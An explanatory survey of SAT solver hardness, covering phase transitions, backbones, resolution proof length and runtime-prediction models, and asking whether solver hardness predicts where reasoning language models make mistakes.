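# Does solver hardness predict where reasoning models fail?

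## The question and the terms it uses

Solving a combinatorial problem means choosing from a finite but usually enormous set of possibilities, such as finding a timetable without clashes, a short round trip through a list of cities, or a setting of switches that satisfies every rule in a specification. Engineers use programs called solvers to search the possibilities systematically. A solver can take more than a hundred times as long on one instance (a concrete problem, such as one school's timetable) as on another of the same size. Much of that difference can be predicted from measurable features of the instances. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) surveys over a decade of statistical models that estimate running time this way, and *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter and colleagues, 2012) tests such models on solvers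 for logical formulas, integer programs and travelling-salesman tours.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They now attempt the same problems and get some instances wrong. Do the features that predict a solver's effort also predict a reasoning model's mistakes?

### A formula small enough to check by hand

Much of the research on this question uses SAT, short for satisfiability. A SAT problem is built from variables that can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so A and "not A" are both literals. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment gives every variable a value. It satisfies a clause if it makes at least one literal in the clause true, and it satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula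 has a satisfying assignment.

Take three variables and three clauses: (A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C). Three variables allow eight assignments.

| A | B | C | Clause that comes out false |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | (not B or not C) |
| true | true | false | (not A or C) |
| true | false | true | none |
| true | false | false | (not A or C) |
| false | true | true | (not B or not C) |
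| false | true | false | none |
| false | false | true | (A or B) |
| false | false | false | (A or B) |

Exactly two assignments satisfy the formula. Either one is a witness, meaning that anyone can put in its values and check each clause to confirm that the formula is satisfiable.

Adding two more clauses, (not A or not C) and (not B or C), gives a five-clause formula that is unsatisfiable. The first rules out the satisfying assignment in which A and C are both true, and the second rules out the one in which B is true and C is false, so none remain. This can also be shown without the table. If A is true, (not A or C) requires C to be true and (not A or not C) requires it to be false. So A must be false, and (A or B) then requires B to be true. But if B is true, (not B or C) requires C to be true and (not B or not C) requires it to be false. No single assignment can show that a formula is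 unsatisfiable. The argument has to cover every case, and it can become very long for larger formulas.

The clause density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, rose from 3/3 = 1 to 5/3, or about 1.67. Density is important in this field because extra clauses can only remove satisfying assignments.

The example is untypical in that its clauses have two literals each, and fast methods exist for such formulas at any size. With three literals per clause, a version known as 3-SAT, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. But the worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular formula is. Leyton-Brown and colleagues point out that solvers often finish hardware and software verification formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables in seconds, but get stuck on handcrafted formulas with a few hundred.

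### What a solver does, and what a conflict is

Writing out the table is impractical for large formulas, since each new variable doubles it and 60 variables need more than a billion billion rows. Modern solvers instead use the method that Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008) describe in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*. The solver picks a variable and gives it a trial value. It then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false, sets the remaining literal to true, and repeats this step (unit propagation) until nothing more follows. If every variable receives a value and no clause fails, the solver has found a witness. If all the literals in a clause are false, the solver has reached a conflict. It works out which earlier choices led to the conflict, records a new clause that forbids that combination, undoes its choices back to a point where the new clause is useful,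 and continues. If a conflict depends on no trial choice, the formula is unsatisfiable.

If a solver tries A = true on the five-clause formula, it derives C = true, which makes (not A or not C) false and produces the first conflict. The solver then learns the clause "not A" and derives B = true and then C = true, which makes (not B or not C) false. This second conflict does not depend on any trial choice, so the search ends. The conflict count is two whichever variable the solver tries first, and zero on the original three-clause formula.

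Different solvers make different choices on larger formulas, so solver hardness means the work that a stated solver needs on an instance, measured in time, trial choices or conflicts. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) uses conflicts as the main measure but warns that the count depends on the solver and its implementation, and that it differs from the length of the shortest possible proof.

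### What a reasoning model does, and what a token budget is

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model spends many of its tokens working through the problem before it answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained such a model by reinforcement learning on hard questions whose answers could be checked reliably and automatically. During training, the model began to check its own work and reflect on it, without large-scale human annotation.

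The written steps can look much like a solver's search. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which R1 worked on a formula with ten variables. R1 set variable 6 to true, found that variable 1 would then have to be both true and false, and went back to try variable 6 as false. A solver's code tracks which values still hold after backtracking. R1 has only its own text for this, and at one point it relied on a value for variable 3 that its backtracking had already undone. It concluded that the formula was unsatisfiable, although a satisfying assignment existed.

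A token budget is a cap on how much a model may write. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its models may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. These tokens count towards the cap even though the user cannot see them, so a model can reach the cap before it writes any visible answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

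A complete solver always returns the right verdict if it runs long enough, so difficulty is measured by its running time. A reasoning model can give a wrong answer or none at all, so studies must decide how to score missing answers. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, count truncated and unreadable outputs as wrong. Verma also scores a missing verdict as wrong, but left one model out of the main results because it gave no readable verdict on 189 of 243 formulas. Under either rule, some recorded failures may be unfinished attempts that would have succeeded with a larger output budget.

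Scores also depend on whether a study asks the model for a verdict (satisfiable or unsatisfiable) or a witness (an assignment that satisfies the formula). If half the formulas in a test are satisfiable, random guessing gets about half the verdicts right. A witness is much harder to guess when satisfying assignments are rare. Es-sebbani and colleagues therefore report the two scores separately. Verma scores only verdicts and acknowledges that a correct one may be a guess.

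Model hardness is, then, how likely a stated model is to fail on an instance under fixed prompting and token limits. Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, put the same idea as a probability. For an instance x, a model m and a fixed protocol π,

p(x) = Pr(a response to x is correct | m, π),

and a lower p(x) means a harder instance for that model. They estimate p(x) by collecting ten responses to each problem and taking the share that are correct.

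Hardness for a solver and hardness for a reasoning model each depend on both the instance and the system trying to solve it. Difficulty for people is a separate measure. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as GPT-OSS-20B received a larger reasoning budget, the problems that were hard for the model matched those that were hard for people less closely. There is no obvious reason to expect the same instances to be hard for solvers and models.

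### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that reasoning models fail on hard problems can mean any of three things, and people often mistakenly treat support for one as support for the others.

The weakest claim is that average accuracy falls as a difficulty setting rises. To test it, a researcher generates many instances at each setting and plots the average score. Hazra and colleagues did this with random 3-SAT formulas of up to ten variables, using clause density as the setting and asking the models for a satisfying assignment where one existed. Accuracy for the models other than R1 dropped to about 10% near the phase transition, the narrow range of densities in which random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable.

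It is hard to infer the cause of such a curve, especially from studies that score only verdicts. Suppose a fraction s of the formulas at some density are satisfiable. A guesser that knows only s can give the more common verdict every time and be right with probability max(s, 1 − s). That probability is close to 1 at low and high densities and falls to 1/2 in the middle, so the guesser's accuracy is lowest around the densities where solvers have the most difficulty. Leyton-Brown and colleagues got 96% of the verdicts right on one set of random formulas by checking only whether the density was below 4.26. Verma makes the same objection to evaluations near the phase transition, and Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ask whether accuracy and similar averages can reliably measure reasoning on SAT.

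A stronger claim is that hardness ranks individual instances of equal size. Average accuracy cannot settle this, because a model that scores 40% at some setting may have a 40% chance on every formula, or it may always solve two formulas in five and never solve the rest. A predictor can find differences between instances only in the second case or something between the two. Distinguishing these possibilities requires repeated responses to each formula. Hong and colleagues give a pair of puzzles with identical clues about the finishing order of seven golfers. Qwen3.5-9B was right all ten times when asked who came last, which one clue states outright, and wrong all ten times when asked who came second-to-last, which requires combining several clues.

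That pair shows that structure can matter when size hardly changes, but not that solver hardness is the structure that matters. To test whether it is, a researcher has to hold size and density nearly constant, choose formulas that take a solver very different amounts of work, and see whether the model makes more errors on the formulas that take more work. Verma argues that anyone who uses solver hardness to measure difficulty for models should first show that it predicts their errors.

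The most ambitious claim is that a curve fitted to today's models forecasts where future models will fail. A close fit to existing results is weak evidence for this, however many instances went into it. The proper test is to fix a forecast before a new model appears and score it afterwards. Solver research offers limited encouragement. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could predict running times for settings of a known solver that were not in their statistical model's training data, but they accept that a statistical approach cannot cover algorithms not yet invented. A new reasoning model, with different training, looks more like a new algorithm than a new setting. In the tests by Hazra and colleagues, for example, R1 scored higher on the hard formulas than the other models did on the easy ones, which a curve fitted to those other models would not have predicted. Hong and colleagues fit a separate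 predictor for each model and leave transfer between models to future work.

How much of this someone needs depends on what they will use it for. A benchmark designer worries about saturation, the point at which the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. An adjustable generator would let the designer produce harder instances as models improve, with a solver supplying the correct answers. It may be enough for the designer that average accuracy falls reliably as the difficulty setting rises, provided that the setting does more than lengthen the prompt. Someone who runs a model day to day wants to know which problems to send to a stronger system, give more computing time or decline to answer. That requires ranking instances by how likely that one model is to fail on them. A forecaster who wants to say how large or intricate a problem next year's models will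 manage needs the claim about future models, and even an excellent predictor of current failures is only a starting point for that.

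## Theory of solver hardness: phase transitions, structure and proof length

3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that a fast method for solving every 3-SAT formula would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so most instances of an NP-complete problem may still be easy. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, report that over two decades of research have not produced a satisfactory mathematical account of the large industrial formulas that solvers handle easily.

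Worst-case results can also concern formulas far larger than any computer could hold. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a method that solves 3-SAT in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectured that no such method exists. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) tightened the analysis of Anthropic's method and still estimated that it overtakes the best older methods only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The older methods remain the better choice for any formula that arises in practice.

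### The random 3-SAT transition

To generate a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. Many random formulas were surprisingly easy for early solvers. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that, with the right distribution and parameter values, random formulas are hard to test for satisfiability. The most important parameter is clause density.

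Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), had already described such a pattern in several other problems. One was graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Earlier researchers had called it almost always easy. Cheeseman and colleagues first removed the parts of each network that don't affect whether a colouring exists, such as points with fewer neighbours than there are colours. Among the reduced networks, the hard ones clustered around a critical number of connections per point, where the probability that a colouring exists drops abruptly from near 1 to near 0.

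The same explanation applies to 3-SAT. At low density, a formula has many solutions and a solver finds one quickly. At high density, the clauses contradict each other after a few choices, so the solver can abandon each branch early. In between, solutions are few or absent, but many assignments satisfy almost every clause. A solver that follows one of these reaches a contradiction only after setting most of the variables, and then has to backtrack a long way.

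Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, traced this easy-hard-easy curve with several million formulas. At 200 variables, their solver's effort peaked in the range where the share of satisfiable formulas falls from nearly all to nearly none. The halfway point, where half the formulas are satisfiable, came at about 854 clauses, a density of 4.27. It came at about 91 clauses for 20 variables, a density of 4.55, and around 19 clauses for three variables, a density above 6. The familiar figure of 4.267 is therefore a limit for large formulas. The largest formulas that Hazra and colleagues gave to language models had ten variables, so their halfway point should come at a density above 4.55.

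For more than thirty years, researchers conjectured but could not prove that the transition settles at a fixed density as formulas grow. Friedgut had proved that the transition becomes ever sharper, but his result did not rule out that its location keeps drifting. Gamarnik (2026) reports in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that Carenini proved the conjecture in 2026 for every clause length of three or more, and that OpenAI soon gave a second proof.

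The number 4.267 comes instead from physicists, who pictured the solutions near the transition as falling into clusters and estimated how many clusters survive as clauses are added. Panchenko (2026) recounts this work in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that the 3-SAT transition lies no higher than the physicists' value, 4.26678. Hajiaghayi and Sorkin proved a lower bound of 3.52 in *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52*, and *Symmetric Rule-Based Achlioptas Processes for Random k-SAT* (2025) still listed it as the best. No proof yet rules out a value between these bounds, but experiments leave little doubt that the true value is close to 4.267.

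Random formulas can have a phase transition and still be easy to solve. With two literals per clause, they switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at a density of 1, but fast methods solve them at every density. Chvátal and Reed proved that this transition exists, which undercuts an earlier inference by Cheeseman and colleagues, who had reported no transition for these formulas and thought there was none because the formulas are easy.

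### Why the average number of solutions misleads

A short calculation gives a first ceiling on the transition. Fix one assignment. A clause on three different variables fails under exactly one of the eight settings of those variables, so a random clause comes out true with probability 7/8. The m clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments. If Z is the number of solutions, its expected value is

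E[Z] = 2^n (7/8)^m.

Because Z is a whole number, the probability that it is at least 1 cannot exceed its average. This is a case of Markov's inequality:

Pr(formula is satisfiable) = Pr(Z ≥ 1) ≤ E[Z].

Writing m = αn, where α is the clause density, turns the average into

E[Z] = (2 · (7/8)^α)^n.

The expression in brackets equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), which is about 5.19. At any fixed density above that, the average shrinks exponentially towards zero as n grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. Many groups have found this bound independently since 1983, according to *A new upper bound for 3-SAT* (2008), which lowered it to 4.4898. The improvements came from counting only some of the solutions, such as those that no small change can turn into another solution ranked higher in a fixed ordering. A formula with many similar solutions then adds much less to the average.

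The average number of solutions falls below one only at a density of 5.19, nearly one clause per variable above the real transition. Between the two densities, the average for large formulas is enormous although almost none of them has a solution, because the few that are satisfiable have very many. A smaller version of this effect appears with 20 variables and 85 clauses, a density of 4.25. Each of the 1,048,576 assignments has a probability of about 0.0000118 of satisfying every clause, so the average is about 12.3 solutions. Yet at the nearby density of 4.2, Crawford and Auton's measurements show that roughly 30% of formulas have no solution. At 200 variables and 854 clauses, the same calculation gives an average of about 48 billion solutions, although half the formulas have none.

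A few formulas with very many solutions account for most of the average number of solutions. If nine formulas have no solution and a tenth has 120, the mean is 12. Random formulas are prone to this because a formula with one solution tends to have others. If, in some solution, every clause containing a given variable has a true literal from another variable, flipping the given variable produces a second solution. Ten such variables, no two of them in the same clause, give 2^10 = 1,024 solutions, while a similar formula might have none. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (2025) reports that the first-moment bound is strictly above the correct value at every density when clauses have three or more literals. Since both quantities appear in an exponent, even a small gap means an exponentially large error in the count.

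E[Z] depends only on n and m, so it is identical for all formulas of the same size and density and cannot rank them.

### Structure inside a single formula

The actual number of solutions differs between formulas of equal size. The three-clause formula from the opening section, (A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C), has two solutions. More solutions generally make the search shorter, because the solver can stop at any of them. But a formula with only one solution may still be easy. Adding the clause (not A or not C) to the example leaves one solution, with A false, B true and C false. If the solver starts with A = false, unit propagation sets the other two values without a conflict.

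A formula's backbone is the set of variables that take the same value in every solution. The four-clause formula's backbone contains all three variables, while the original three-clause formula has no backbone because its two solutions differ on every variable. If a solver gives a backbone variable the wrong value, it has to prove that no solution has that value before it can correct the mistake. This takes one conflict in the small example but may take millions in a large formula.

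Backbones also help to explain the transition. Gamarnik, who calls the backbone variables frozen, observes that a new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all its variables are frozen and every literal has the wrong sign. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random three-literal clause does this with probability

(f / 2n)^3.

With half the variables frozen, a random clause has a 1/64 chance of removing all remaining solutions. Adding clauses can only enlarge the backbone while the formula stays satisfiable, so on average it takes at most 64 more random clauses to make the formula unsatisfiable, regardless of the number of variables. Large backbones in random formulas therefore occur only in a short stretch just before satisfiability is lost, close to where solver effort peaks.

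A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, leave a formula some fast method can solve. For example, a formula might have the clauses (A or B or D), (not A or C or D), (not B or not C or not D). Setting D to true satisfies the first two and leaves (not B or not C). Setting D to false satisfies the third and leaves (A or B), (not A or C). Either way only two-literal clauses remain, which can be solved quickly, so D alone is a backdoor. It is a strong backdoor because both of its values leave an easy formula. A weak backdoor needs only one combination of values that leaves an easy and satisfiable formula. Dreier, Ganian and colleagues (2026), in *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time*, credit the idea to Williams, Gomes and Selman.

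Given a strong backdoor of ten variables in a formula of a thousand, a solver would have to solve at most 2^10 = 1,024 easy formulas instead of searching 2^1000 assignments. But finding a small backdoor can itself be hard, and a solver that branches on other variables first gains little from the backdoor.

Treewidth measures how far a formula is from having the shape of a tree. It is defined on a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. A cover of this graph is a set of overlapping groups of points, arranged in a tree. Every point must be in some group, every line must have both ends in the same group, and the groups containing any one point must be connected to each other in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in a cover where that group is as small as possible. The chain (A or B), (not B or C), (not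 C or D) needs only the groups {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}, so its treewidth is 1. The earlier three-clause formula joins all three pairs of variables and needs one group of three, so its treewidth is 2.

When treewidth is low, a method can work through the groups one at a time. In the chain, once the method has recorded which values of B are compatible with some value of A, it can discard A. With treewidth w, each group has at most 2^(w+1) settings, so for any fixed w, the total time grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

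These features give guarantees, but they do not separate easy practical formulas from hard ones well. Li and colleagues report that many industrial formulas are easy despite having large treewidth, and that industrial formulas can have large or small backdoors. Some of these features are also impractical as predictors. For example, anyone who knows a formula's exact number of solutions already knows whether it is satisfiable without running a solver.

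### Resolution and the length of proofs

A more direct measure of difficulty for unsatisfiable formulas is the length of the shortest proof that no solution exists. Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which combines a clause containing a variable X with one containing "not X" to derive a clause with all their other literals. For example, (A or B) and (not A or C) give (B or C). The proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

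The five-clause formula from the opening section has a proof of four steps:

1. (not A or C) and (not A or not C) give (not A).
2. (A or B) and (not A) give (B).
3. (not B or C) and (not B or not C) give (not B).
4. (B) and (not B) give the empty clause.

This matters for solvers because many of them produce such a proof as they run. Beame, Karp and colleagues explain this in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* for Davis-Putnam procedures, the backtracking searches that today's solvers developed from. When such a procedure finishes on an unsatisfiable formula, the record of its steps contains a resolution proof. The length of the shortest proof therefore sets a minimum on the running time, however well the procedure chooses its variables. This limit also applies to the clause-learning solvers described earlier, because clause learning is a form of resolution. A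 short proof doesn't guarantee a short running time, though, because the solver may fail to find it.

Pigeonhole formulas are the classic case of a simple fact with long resolution proofs. They assert that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Each variable represents whether a particular pigeon is in a particular hole. One clause per pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons forbids them to share it. Three pigeons and two holes give six variables and nine clauses. Counting pigeons and holes shows at once that the formula is unsatisfiable, but resolution has no counting step. Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of unsatisfiability for these formulas must grow exponentially with n.

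A later version of the argument relies on wide clauses, which, roughly, involve a large share of all the pigeon-hole pairs. Every proof must contain at least one. Placing a pigeon in a well-chosen hole makes many wide clauses true, and true clauses can be removed from the proof. If a proof had only a few wide clauses, a few placements would remove them all and leave a proof of a smaller pigeonhole formula with no wide clauses, which is impossible. Every proof must therefore contain exponentially many. In Verma's measurements, the solver Glucose went from 7 conflicts with four pigeons to 7,100 with eight.

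### Parity formulas on two kinds of graph

Tseitin formulas express an impossible parity requirement on a graph, a set of vertices joined by edges. Each edge is a variable, and each vertex has a charge of 0 or 1. The number of true edges at a vertex must be even if its charge is 0 and odd if its charge is 1. Each true edge is counted at two vertices, so these numbers always add up to an even total. If the charges add up to an odd number, no assignment can satisfy the formula.

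The smallest interesting case is a triangle with edges x, y and z and charges 1, 0 and 0. Exactly one of x and y must be true, y must equal z, and x must equal z. As clauses, these constraints are (x or y), (not x or not y), (y or not z), (not y or z), (x or not z), (not x or z).

Proof length depends on how well connected the graph is. Adding up the requirements of any set S of vertices leaves a constraint on only the edges that leave S, because edges inside S count twice and cancel. If a clause in a resolution proof truly depends on every vertex in S, it has to mention every edge leaving S, because flipping any one of them would change the parity. Each starting clause depends on one vertex, and the empty clause depends on all of them. A clause produced by a resolution step depends on at most as many vertices as its two parent clauses combined, so some clause in the proof must depend on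 between one third and two thirds of the vertices.

In an expander, a graph without bottlenecks, that clause is very wide. Li and colleagues define edge expansion as the smallest value of

(number of edges leaving S) / (number of vertices in S)

over all sets S with at most half the vertices. In a family of expanders this value stays above some positive constant as the graphs grow, so any set holding a fixed share of the vertices has a proportionate number of edges leaving it. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed how width forces length. If the starting clauses are short and every proof contains a clause with at least w literals, every proof has at least about exp(c·w²/n) steps, where c is a positive constant. With w proportional to n, this is exponential in n.

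A ladder graph has two long rails joined by rungs. If a proof covers the vertices rung by rung from one end, only two edges, one on each rail, connect the covered part to the rest. The proof can then use short clauses to track the parity of those two edges, and its length grows only polynomially. Cutting a ladder of L rungs in the middle shows that its expansion is at most 2/L, which tends to zero as the ladder grows.

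Verma built expander and ladder formulas with nearly the same clause density to test language models on them. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose needed a median of 5,550 conflicts on the expanders and 117 on the ladders. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers at the larger sizes.

Exponential bounds describe how proof length grows with formula size, however, and can be misleading for small formulas. Random formulas at a fixed density well above the transition also need exponentially long resolution proofs, although the exponent shrinks as density rises. Yet Glucose needed a median of only 43.5 conflicts on Verma's random unsatisfiable formulas with 60 variables and a density of 6, fewer than on the ladders, which have polynomial-length proofs.

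### Hardness relative to a method

The parity formulas that are hard for resolution are easy for Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations by adding and subtracting them. Each vertex gives one equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For the triangle these are x + y = 1, y + z = 0 and x + z = 0, and their sum is 0 = 1. Adding all the equations refutes an expander formula of any size in the same way. For any system of this kind, the number of steps in Gaussian elimination grows no faster than about the cube of the number of equations and variables. A solver that handles the clauses one by one and never recovers the equations does not get this speedup.

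Pigeonhole formulas have a similar shortcut. Cutting planes, a technique from integer programming, works with inequalities instead of clauses. It gives a short proof of the contradiction by adding up the inequalities for the pigeons, which require at least n + 1 placements, and those for the holes, which allow at most n.

Even for random 3-SAT, the hardness curve varies with the solver. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues, in *Random 3-SAT* (2003), held density fixed and measured how median running time grew with the number of variables. For GRASP, a clause-learning solver, growth changed from polynomial to exponential near a density of 3.8. For CPLEX, an integer-programming solver, the change came near 3. For CUDD, which builds a compact diagram of all the solutions, it came somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and running time showed no peak near the satisfiability transition. All three changes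 lie well below that transition, at 4.267, so events there, such as the growth of the backbone, cannot explain where exponential effort begins. Above the transition, running times for GRASP and CPLEX still grew exponentially but with a smaller exponent, so Coarfa and colleagues prefer the name "easy-hard-less-hard" to the usual "easy-hard-easy".

The same dependence may explain a disagreement about low densities. Gent and Walsh (1994) reported rare but extraordinarily hard formulas in the region where nearly all formulas are satisfiable. Crawford and Auton searched that region with their own solver and found that even the hardest formulas there were many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable ones near the crossover.

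A reasoning model is not tied to any one of these methods. If it recognises a pigeonhole formula, it can settle it in one sentence by counting pigeons and holes. It might add up the parity equations of a Tseitin formula, or it might go through cases as a backtracking solver does, and then its work would grow in the same way. The length of the shortest resolution proof therefore sets a minimum on how much a model must write to reach a correct verdict only if the model reasons by resolution.

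## Statistical models that predict solver runtime

An empirical hardness model estimates how many seconds a particular solver will spend on a particular formula. To build one, researchers run the solver on many instances, measure features of each, and fit a statistical model that predicts running time from those features. Bounds on proof length don't give this estimate because they describe how whole families of formulas behave as they grow.

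### Building the model

The builder first chooses a distribution of instances, such as all the industrial formulas from past SAT competitions or the output of a random generator. Everything the model learns depends on this choice. The builder then writes code to compute the features and records how long the solver takes on each instance.

These models predict the logarithm of running time, because running times range so widely that a few very long runs would otherwise dominate the fit. In base 10, runs of 1, 10 and 1,000 seconds become 0, 1 and 3, and an error of one unit always means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

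One way to fit the model is ridge regression, which Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, used to predict the running times of seven SAT solvers. The predicted log runtime is a weighted sum w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists selected features of instance x and products of pairs of features. The products let the effect of one feature depend on another, so that density can matter more in large formulas than in small ones. Training chooses the weights w that minimise

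Σ (yᵢ − w · φ(xᵢ))² + δ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the measured log runtime of instance i. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the fit stable when several features carry nearly the same information. Xu and colleagues set δ to 0.001.

A random forest averages the predictions of several regression trees. Each tree sorts the training instances into groups using a different set of yes/no questions about their features, such as whether the density exceeds 4. To predict a new instance's log runtime, a tree finds the group the instance belongs to and returns the average log runtime of the training instances in that group.

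Researchers collecting training data stop solver runs that reach a time limit. A run stopped at 1,200 seconds shows only that the solver needs more than 1,200. Dropping such runs removes the hardest instances from the data, and recording them as 1,200 makes them look easier than they are. Xu and colleagues found both shortcuts significantly worse than a method from survival analysis, which estimates lifespans from data that include people still alive. The method fits a model, uses it to estimate how long each stopped run would have lasted given that it exceeded the limit, refits the model with these estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter and colleagues stopped all training runs at the same limit, and versions of the method gave unbiased predictions only up to about twice that limit.

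The last step is to test the model on instances that played no part in fitting it. In ten-fold cross-validation, the builder divides the instances into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. A common measure of error is the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ),

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for instance i. With base-10 logarithms, an RMSE of 0.5 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.

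### What the features measure

Hutter and colleagues list 138 features for SAT. The table shows one feature from each of five groups and its value for the three-clause formula from the opening section: (A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C).

| Group | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Size | number of clauses divided by number of variables | 3/3 = 1 |
| Graph structure | number of other variables that each variable shares a clause with | 2 for every variable |
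| Balance of literals | appearances of each variable without "not", divided by appearances with it | 1 for every variable |
| Closeness to Horn form | share of clauses with at most one literal that lacks "not" | 2/3 |
| Short probing runs | number of values that unit propagation forces after one trial choice | 2 for every choice |

The Horn group is useful because formulas made up entirely of Horn clauses can be solved quickly. A feature like balance takes many values across the variables and clauses of a large formula, so the model receives summaries such as the mean, minimum and maximum.

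Probing features come from running a solver briefly and recording what happens. One group measures the number and length of the clauses that a clause-learning solver records in two seconds. Another uses a statistical method to estimate, for each variable, the probability that it has the same value in every solution. These estimates give a rough picture of the backbone without requiring a solution.

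The models use 121 features for integer programs, including how far the solver CPLEX gets in five seconds, and 64 for travelling-salesperson problems, including the length of the shortest network that connects all the cities.

Some features take so long to compute that the prediction isn't worth the time. On industrial formulas, the full set of SAT features took 231 seconds to compute on average and over an hour and a half at worst, while the quick features took 24 seconds on average. Most of the slow features add little, and on every SAT benchmark the models predicted about as well without the slowest group. Earlier studies that Hutter and colleagues review often found that five to ten well-chosen features did as well as their full sets.

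### How accurate the predictions are

Hutter and colleagues compared six kinds of model on 11 algorithms and what they call 35 instance distributions, which are actually pairings of an algorithm with one of 17 sets of instances. Random forests performed best overall and on all the SAT pairings.

One test was to predict how long the solver MiniSat would take on a mixture of industrial, handmade and random formulas from SAT competitions. Its running times spanned almost six orders of magnitude. The random forest's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 3 (an RMSE of 0.47 in log10 runtime), and those of one version of ridge regression by a factor of ten. Accuracy depended on the solver and the instances. For SAT solvers, the random forest's typical error ranged from a factor of 1.2 for MiniSat on software-verification formulas to 7.6 for tnm, a local-search solver, on satisfiable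 random formulas. For the solver Gurobi on a varied collection of integer programs, the typical error was a factor of 15.

Large formulas tend to take longer to solve, so a model could look accurate by using size alone. To check this, Hutter and colleagues also fitted random forests to only the features that take almost no time to compute, which for SAT were the numbers of variables and clauses. The table gives typical errors as multiplicative factors.

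| Solver and formulas | Two counts only | All 138 features |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, random | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| MiniSat, industrial | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| MiniSat, IBM hardware verification | 13 | 1.5 |
| SPEAR, software verification | 3.5 | 2.2 |

A forest given both counts can approximate their ratio, so this baseline already includes most of what density can contribute. The other features still cut the error substantially. They also helped on 2,000 integer programs for planning a grizzly bear corridor, all with 466 variables. For CPLEX, the typical error fell from a factor of 5.9 with the simplest features to a factor of 3 with all of them. The features can therefore be used to rank instances of nearly equal size by difficulty, at least for solvers.

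### Choosing among solvers that disagree

SATzilla is a solver that uses these predictions to choose among several existing solvers, with a separate runtime model for each. Given a new formula, it first runs one or two of the solvers for a few seconds in case the formula is easy. If they don't solve it, SATzilla computes the features, predicts how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If the features take too long to compute, as they did for 19% of industrial formulas, it runs a default solver instead.

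The method is useful only if different formulas are hard for different solvers. Otherwise, one solver would always be the best choice. Xu and colleagues tested seven solvers on formulas that at least one of the seven could solve within 1,200 seconds. The table shows the percentage of these formulas that each of four solvers solved.

| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kcnfs06 | 81 | 33 | 13 |
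| March_dl04 | 85 | 80 | 42 |
| MiniSat 2.0 | 62 | 73 | 76 |
| Eureka | 40 | 59 | 84 |

Industrial formulas are by far the hardest of the three kinds for Kcnfs06 but the easiest for Eureka. Which individual formulas are hard also depends on the solver. Xu and colleagues compared March_dl04 with SAPS, a local-search solver, after excluding the formulas that March_dl04 solved within five seconds. Both solvers could solve 487 of the remaining formulas, and the correlation between their running times on those was only 0.118.

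SATzilla benefited greatly from this disagreement, averaging 159 seconds on a test set that combined all three kinds of formula, compared with 389 for March_dl04, the best single solver. In the 2007 SAT Competition, its versions won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. Its ridge regression often predicted runtimes that were several times too high or too low, but the predictions only had to be good enough to pick a fast solver.

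If solvers differ this much in which problems take them longest, a language model's errors may not track any one solver's running time. A study that finds no link between a model's errors and MiniSat's running time rules out only one measure of solver hardness. Trying many solvers until one matches doesn't solve this, because the match may be due to chance.

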